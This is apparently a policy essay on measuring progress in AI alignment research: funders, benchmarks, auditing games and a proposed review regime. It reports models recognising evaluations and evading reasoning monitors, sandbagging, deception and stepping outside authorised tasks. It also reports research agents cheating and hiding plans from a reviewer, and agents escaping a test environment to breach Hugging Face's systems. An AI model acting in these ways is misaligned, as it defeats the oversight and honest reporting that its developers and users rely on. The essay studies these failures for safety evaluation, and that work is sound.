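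The goal also changed. In 2024, Dalrymple planned to help create a worldwide scientific consensus that the most powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, says in a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now aims to make software and infrastructure more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and has moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs.

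ARIA published its reasons and kept the old thesis online, so anyone can compare the two. A change that follows from a failed assumption is also easier to defend than an unannounced one. The change has still moved the programme some distance from alignment. Ammann lists whether alignment methods will keep working as an open question on which the programme depends. In the new thesis, ARIA also expects the most important applications to come after the programme has ended, so no programme review will cover them.

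The cybersecurity work may at least have a good milestone, because surviving an expert attacker is harder to fake than finishing a report. ARIA's 2026 call offered separate funding to teams that build and verify critical software and to teams that attack it. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which verified software held up against sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter. The results ARIA has highlighted so far are more modest. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their work and identified promising uses.

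### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, spends far more on the field than either British programme. In early 2025 it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on a single call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, for which applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

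Coefficient has also made its reviews shorter. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. It argues that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, in which case a careful six-month review would use up a good part of the time available. That argument is fair if the forecast is right, but the shorter process relies heavily on the judgement of two people.

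The largest of these grants, $160 million, went to Resolution. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million as a base and the other $52 million as conditional on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Both conditions concern growth, so Resolution could meet them by recruiting well and finding uses for more computers, without learning anything about alignment. It could also learn something important with a small staff.

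It would have been hard to write a better condition. Resolution's founders say they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, so they plan to pursue many at once. They would also regard strong evidence that alignment is very difficult as a useful result, and paying them only for success would penalise them for finding it. They name the problem a funder needs them to solve, "knowing the difference between apparent progress and real progress", and hope to solve it by checking each idea against both mathematical theory and experiments.

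Coefficient calls its spending figures a "proxy" for finding good opportunities and says it would put impact ahead of moving money. The successes it describes are mainly grants and growing organisations. A survey of the whole field can't easily fill this gap in measuring impact. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), produced with Coefficient's support, acknowledges that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that researchers can already write papers about.

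### How often reviewers agree on a safety proposal

Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its impact, so AI models that could do some of the reviewing would help a great deal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good safety research from bad, using 92 pairs of research proposals in which experts had labelled the better one. The best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

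Guessing would score 50%, so even the human figure leaves a lot of disagreement. This fits the studies of medical grants, where reviewers often differed over strong applications. The model's 60% is weaker evidence than it looks, because random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. It was also the best result among the models, and the best of several scores is more likely to be high by chance.

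Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) repeated the test with three newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and the other two scored near it. The sample is too small to show that models have become worse at judging safety research, but there is no sign that they have improved at it, even though these models were much more capable than their predecessors in other ways. A funder that used them to rank proposals today would be adding a nearly random element to its decisions.

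TASTE measures whether a model agrees with the field's present judgement, including any mistaken assumptions the field shares. Nobody yet knows which proposal in each of the 92 pairs would have helped more, so a model could in principle disagree with the experts' labels and be right.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

AI laboratories mostly measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from how capable a model is. The title refers to presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

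The researchers first gave many language models standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so the results can be combined into one capability score. The researchers did this with principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then ranked the same models on a safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the ranking by capability score. A correlation near 1 means the safety benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as the capability score, and one near 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

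The correlation was about 0.8 for several popular benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests whether they can predict ordinary moral judgements. It was much weaker for some tests of bias and of resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

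How a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. Researchers often want to know whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of this, also rewards a model for accuracy, and it correlated very closely with capability. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had little correlation with capability.

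When the correlation is high, a funder cannot easily tell whether alignment work improved a score, because the score would have risen anyway. If a laboratory spends $50 million on alignment and its next model does better on TruthfulQA, the extra computing power that went into the model may explain the whole gain. Cancer survival rates presented the same difficulty when doctors began to diagnose tumours earlier, because the rates could rise even if patients lived no longer.

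There are two good objections to reading too much into this correlation. A capable model that gives fewer false answers about medicine is safer for the person asking, whatever caused the improvement. Companies also tend to put more safety work into their biggest models, so some of the correlation could come from that work. Ren and colleagues' method can't separate the effect of safety work from that of capability, because it compares finished models and doesn't vary the safety training on its own. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark measures safety either, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would also have one.

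The same group later avoided part of the problem with *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). Most "honesty" benchmarks check whether a model's statements are true, which depends on how much it knows. MASK uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then gives the model a reason to say something else, and counts a lie only if the two answers conflict. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest, and many leading models lied readily under pressure. This supports the warning in *Safetywashing*, because truthfulness scores had made those models look more honest than they were.

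### Models that recognise a test

All these benchmarks rely on a model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes that doubtful.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Models read 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each source, and estimated how likely each was to be a test. Given one test and one real conversation picked at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher probability 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The researchers asked the models directly, so the study shows what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they notice unprompted.

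Other work in 2025 found that models noticed tests without being asked about them, and behaved differently as a result. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model), Anthropic wrote that the model mentioned it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When its researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

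*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, shows how a model's awareness of being tested can distort a measure. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid "covert actions", such as breaking a rule and hiding it, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also changed the model's written reasoning to make it more or less aware of the test, and found that awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the fall may therefore have come from the model getting better at spotting tests, so the 0.4% can't be taken as the rate in ordinary use.

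The problem persisted in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The second finding bears on the first because researchers often detect evaluation awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, and a model that recognised a test without writing so would look less aware than it was.

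An AI model can change its behaviour because it is being measured, even if the testers are careful and honest. Cancer statistics had many faults, but not this one. Doctors could diagnose a tumour earlier and a registry could misclassify it, but counting tumours did not change how fast they grew. The people gaming or misreading the figures were also separate from the disease, so an auditor could find them.

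The distortion in test scores caused by models recognising tests gets harder to correct over time. Recognising a test depends partly on general ability, so tests may become less reliable as models become more capable and the results matter more. If a laboratory trains a model on cases the model failed, it may learn to behave better or to recognise that kind of case, and its score will improve either way. Keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still recognise a new question as a test.

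### A release that alignment tests stopped

Even imperfect tests can change what a company does. OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but on 28 September Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

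This was a full milestone because failing the test had a consequence, which was expensive for a company competing to release models quickly. The failure was also stronger evidence than a pass would have been. Dalrymple had argued in 2024 that finding a problem in an evaluation is good evidence that the problem exists, while finding none gives very little confidence that a model is safe. Evaluation awareness strengthens his point, because some models misbehave less when they recognise a test, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

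OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself, so the case is weak evidence of what it would do under heavier commercial pressure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, which at least suggests that the decision was not an exception.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November instead. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that it scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file, although extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduced this. The scores are consistent with OpenAI having fixed what was wrong with GPT-6.1, but also with the model having become better at recognising the tests. OpenAI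 cannot tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

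## Milestones that could track a large alignment programme

Funders of a large alignment programme would face the same difficulty as OpenAI at every review, because good scores alone would not show that the models had improved. Five kinds of milestone might help: making known failures rarer, finding deliberately planted flaws, meeting dated forecasts, getting outsiders to use the programme's tools, and writing safety cases that withstand criticism. Planted flaws are probably the most informative, because whoever planted them knows the right answer.

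### Reducing failures that already have a test

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to make ten known alignment failures rarer. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and revealing private information. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. They read the literature, proposed a training method, and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

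The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 80%, the method had closed half the gap to 100% and scored 0.5. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Bailar preferred a single death rate for all cancers for a similar reason. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

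The agents reduced all ten failures. The researchers had also prepared a held-out test for each failure, kept from the people and systems it measures until someone uses it. The top method for every failure also beat the untrained model on this test, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

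This kind of milestone has an advantage over the benchmark scores that laboratories usually publish. The researchers compared the same model before and after training, so safetywashing is unlikely to explain the gain. But they did not check whether the improvement survives further training on other tasks. Passing also gives no evidence about failures that have no benchmark. GAO knew that the cancers with dramatic gains were a small share of the total, but nobody knows what share of the ways a model can go wrong these ten failures represent.

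A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating by the agents in 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method and hoped for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the training data copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight, an agent disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

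A funder could prevent most of this by having an outside tester keep a benchmark that the team has never seen. The team would name one method in advance, and the tester would use it to train five fresh copies of the model. The team would pass if the copies closed at least half the gap on average without losing general ability.

The tester should use each benchmark only once. Chen and colleagues made their held-out benchmarks a less independent test by using the scores to choose which methods to test further. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's alignment score on Petri, an open-source tool that tests models in simulated conversations, to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. That is impressive, but Sonnet had been optimising the Petri results throughout.

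### Finding planted flaws

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave four teams a model that secretly tried to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite this as evidence that auditors need to see more than a model's replies.

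People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 flaws, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained the models not to admit the flaw. Using only chat, the agent identified the flaw in 35.5% of attempts. With its best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, it succeeded in 58%. The agent could make ten guesses about each model and every model had a flaw, so the experiment could not measure false alarms.

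*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors on both clean models and models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately hid an ability during a test. One team, based mainly at UK AISI, prepared two sandbagging models and three clean ones, and added harmless oddities such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on the five models, wrongly accused all three clean ones and missed one of the sandbaggers. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This time they caught the sandbagger they had missed, but they classified only two of the five models correctly.

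Passing such an audit would show that a team can find the kinds of flaws people plant, but natural flaws may be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) collects odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma model kept giving the wrong range for a function that picks random numbers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1.

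Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI predictor which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, and gave it three tools for reading the model's internal activity. All three had helped auditors find planted flaws, but none improved the predictions. They suggest that a planted flaw shows up inside a model as something unrelated to the conversation, while the cause of a natural error is usually an ordinary feature of the prompt. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a flaw, so this result doesn't prove that the tools would fail in a real audit, but it is a good reason not to assume that success with planted flaws will carry over.

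The closest parallel in the cancer programmes is the evidence of virus-like particles that Endicott took to Congress in 1964. Like an audit, it compared known cases with known controls. Even finding the particles in every child with leukaemia would not have shown that they caused the disease.

A programme that builds its own test models could easily raise its detection rate by planting obvious flaws, without getting any better at auditing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model put its planted bias into words and how often an auditor found the bias by questioning the model.

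A funder could pay a rival group to plant the flaws, with a bonus for each one that the auditors miss. The funder would also need rules to ensure the flaws are real. For example, Taylor and colleagues required every sandbagging model to do at least ten percentage points better on some test when given a secret password.

### A worked audit

Suppose a tester gives auditors 40 models in random order, 20 with a planted flaw and 20 clean. The auditors find 16 of the flaws and wrongly report flaws in 3 of the clean models. Their detection rate is 16/20, or 80%, and their false-alarm rate is 3/20, or 15%.

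Those rates are uncertain because the samples are small. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed proportion *p*, a sample of *n* models and *z* = 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, this comes to (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192, or about 58% to 92%. The interval for the false-alarm rate is about 5% to 36%. If the auditors found 18 flaws the following year, the funder could not conclude that the auditors had improved. With 200 flawed models and the same detection rate, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%.

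Even if auditors detect 80% of flawed models, most of the models they flag could be clean if flaws are rare. Suppose 1 in 20 models in ordinary use has a flaw of this kind. Among 1,000 models, the auditors would find 40 of the 50 flawed ones and wrongly flag about 143 of the 950 clean ones, so only about 22% of the flagged models would be flawed.

Suppose the tester then publishes the flaws and the teams spend a year building a detector for each. The table gives invented results for a second year, when the tester runs the audit twice, once with the old flaws and once with new ones.

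| Audit | Flaws found | Detection rate (95% interval) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, unfamiliar flaws | 16 of 20 | 80% (58% to 92%) | 3 of 20 |
| Second year, the same flaws | 20 of 20 | 100% (84% to 100%) | 1 of 20 |
| Second year, new flaws | 15 of 20 | 75% (53% to 89%) | 3 of 20 |

A funder who saw only the perfect score would think the problem was nearly solved, but the audit with new flaws shows no sign of progress. The interval of 84% to 100% is calculated correctly, but it is only valid if the 20 flaws are a sample of all the flaws a model might have. They stopped being a reasonable sample when the teams began to study those 20 in particular. Similarly, if developers trained their models to avoid the 20 flaws, the models would look safer than they were.

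New flaws can also be too similar. In the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best tool found 86.6% of the flaws in one group of models, which had learned them from documents describing the flaws. In another group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a tester plants all 20 flaws in the same way, a single trick may find nearly all of them, and the interval greatly understates the true uncertainty.

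### Dated forecasts

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. One of the field's best-known deadlines comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. The longer range is closer to a forecast, while the 2027 date is closer to a target like von Eschenbach's goal for cancer deaths.

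The 2027 goal also resembles the "realistic" brain model that was due in 2023. Amodei did not define "reliably", "most" or "model problems", so people could look at the same results at the end of 2027 and disagree about whether Anthropic had succeeded.

The results so far are mixed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. One copy of the model describes the activity, another tries to reconstruct it from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Anthropic tried the tool on a model with one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, an auditor using the tool found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for an auditor using other tools.

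That is at least a fourfold improvement, but detection is still far from reliable. Anthropic also warns that the descriptions are sometimes wrong, and this was one of the three tools that gave Karvonen and colleagues no better predictions. With about a year left, Anthropic seems unlikely to meet the goal in its plain sense, although the field can change a lot in a year.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has argued for judging progress differently, by testing its work on "proxy tasks", which researchers can check on today's models and which connect to a definite safety goal. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why Nanda's team adopted this approach and stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team had spent much of 2024 on a method for splitting a model's internal activity into simpler parts, and had measured progress largely by how accurately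 it could rebuild the activity from those parts. The accuracy improved, but the team could not tell what the improvement would let anyone do.

A forecast about a useful task would also be easier to judge than Amodei's goal. A team might predict, for example, that by December 2027 auditors using its tools will find at least 80% of new planted flaws, with no more than 10% false alarms, and that auditors without the tools will find less than 60%. If the prediction came true, it would show that the tools help with such flaws and that the team understands its own field, though not that planted flaws were the right thing to study.

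Teams could game forecasts by predicting only what they are sure to achieve, or by reinterpreting the wording later. To prevent this, an outside judge could choose the questions, fix their wording and ask each team for probabilities. The judge can then grade the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A team that gave 90% to something that did not happen would score 0.81, and one that gave 50% would score 0.25. A single score is very weak evidence of a team's accuracy because it could be luck, so the judge could average the scores from, say, 20 forecasts.

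### Use by outsiders

Chen, Sheshadri and Karvonen's teams all used Petri, but this is not outside adoption, because Anthropic published the tool and its staff or research fellows worked on all three studies. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, the auditing agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when it was given Petri's summaries, partly because it followed Petri's leads instead of exploring for itself.

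A stricter milestone would require ten teams with no money or staff from the programme to use a tool to find or fix a fault in one of their own models within a year of the tool's release. An independent specialist would also have to agree that the teams would have struggled without the tool.

A similar test could apply to datasets. Goyal and colleagues built an experiment on Liars' Bench, another group's collection of lies and honest replies from language models. They found that access to one layer of a model's internal activity helps a lie detector a great deal, and that access to further layers adds much less. That result depended on the dataset, so it would count towards the milestone.

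The nearest precedents are EBRAINS and the virus programme's reagents. The reagents would have easily and deservedly passed a test of outside use, although the programme never produced its vaccine. Outside use shows that a tool solves a problem somebody has today, which may have little to do with aligning much more capable models.

A low count is also hard to interpret, because a good tool might still have few users. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out that users of these tools need a deep understanding of a model's internals and of specialised software. The most powerful models are also often proprietary, so outsiders can't examine them.

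A programme could inflate its figures by paying friendly laboratories to adopt its tools or by bundling them with popular software. Interviews with randomly chosen users, as suggested for EBRAINS, would help expose this.

### Safety cases that survive criticism

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so its proposal is weaker than a requirement to produce them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by staff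 and public release. Each of those steps would be a natural point to require a safety case.

Writing the document becomes a milestone, rather than only a deliverable, if critics whom the developer did not choose get several weeks with the model and the evidence, and if the case passes only when they cannot disprove any claim its conclusion depends on.

Outsiders had far less freedom after OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

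Goyal and colleagues' experiments help to show which of those limits matter most. In one, an auditor had to decide whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or substituted its answer to a different question, and access to the model's internal activity was decisive. More questions and more computing power helped more than access did in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Restricted access therefore most hinders critics who suspect that a developer has doctored the evidence.

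A safety case can survive honest criticism and still be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers what could happen if AI agents did most alignment research and none of them tried to sabotage it. Many of the tasks have no clear right answer and are hard to supervise, so the research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. Developers would then be confident in a model that was not aligned. The Zinder committee is a useful comparison because it shared the central belief of the virus programme it reviewed.

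Developers could also game this milestone by narrowing the claim to something true but useless, such as "the model did not deceive anyone in our tests", so the funder should write the claim. The funder could also test the critics by planting ten errors in their copy of the case, for example by leaving out a failed experiment or changing a sample size, and correcting them afterwards. If the critics found only three, their approval of the rest of the case would be weak evidence that it was sound.

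### A proposed review regime

What follows is a proposal, and its numbers are starting points for argument. The funder would appoint two panels of seven people, who would see the same evidence and not confer until both had written their conclusions. Each panel would include:

- two alignment researchers from outside the programme
- two specialists in measurement from other fields, such as clinical trials
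- someone who breaks into computer systems for a living
- someone who has tried to use the programme's tools
- a scientist who doubts the programme's central assumption

Nobody who received money from the programme could sit on a panel. Members would serve four years, with some leaving each year, so that somebody always remembered what the programme had promised. Two panels would reveal the kind of disagreement that discussion hid in the NIH experiments. TASTE suggests that alignment experts often disagree too.

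The panels would meet every six months, because an annual review could easily cover models that developers had already replaced. Once a year they would also compare the work with the programme's original goal and read the reasons managers had recorded for any change. A separate testing office, answerable to the funder rather than the programme's managers, would build the tests and keep them secret. After each audit it would publish the flaws and not use them again.

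| Milestone | What the office keeps back | Result that would stop a line of work |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures | A new benchmark, used once | In two successive rounds, the method closes less than a tenth of the gap |
| Planted flaws | The flaws, how it planted them, and which models are clean | In two successive audits, a tool adds less than 5 percentage points to the detection rate |
| Forecasts | Nothing, since the wording is public | Over 20 forecasts, the team's average Brier score is worse than 0.25, which it could get by always saying 50% |
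| Outside use | The names of the users it will interview | Two years after release, none of 50 randomly chosen users needed the tool |
| Safety cases | The errors it has planted | Critics disprove an essential claim and the team cannot repair the argument by the next meeting |

The rule for planted flaws shows how patient a funder might need to be. Suppose auditors with a tool examine 100 flawed models, while auditors without it examine another 100 and find half the flaws. A tool that really raised the detection rate by 15 percentage points would fall below the 5-point threshold by chance in about 7% of audits, and in both of two audits well under 1% of the time. About 40% of the time, a useless tool would pass at least one of the two audits by chance, and so would not be stopped. To stop useless work sooner, a funder would have to accept stopping more good tools too, or pay for larger audits.

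A manager with authority over all the teams would carry out the decision, as at ARPA-E. A team whose work was stopped would keep part of its money for a year and could apply again with a new reason to expect success. This protection, similar to what HHMI's scientists had, would give teams less reason to hide bad results.

### What the milestones would miss

Milestones favour problems that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues could set their agents to work on deception because a benchmark for it existed. A mathematician studying what it means for a model to have a goal might go years without producing anything these tests could assess. Critics of judging research by useful tasks also argue that major discoveries often come from people who could not have said beforehand what their work was for.

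The funder could reserve a fifth of the budget for research without milestones, on terms of at least five years, and have the panels judge it only on quality. That would protect some of this work, but many young researchers would probably still choose subjects that the other four-fifths would fund. There is also no good way to calculate the right share.

Milestones are harder to set for finding unknown failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark. Planted flaws help a little, since the auditors don't know what they are looking for, but somebody had to think of each flaw to plant it. A funder also can't sensibly ask for two new kinds of failure by June, because a team under pressure would split a familiar failure in two or give a trivial one an alarming name.

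The testing office could instead record each serious failure discovered after a model's release and whether any earlier test had caught it. Cancer screening programmes keep a similar record of tumours that appear between screenings. If the tests had missed most of the serious failures, the panels would know that good results on the other milestones meant little. The record would depend on how many people used a model and how closely they watched it, so a year with few recorded failures would be weak evidence of safety. And if a failure did enormous damage the first time it happened, the record would come too late to help prevent it.
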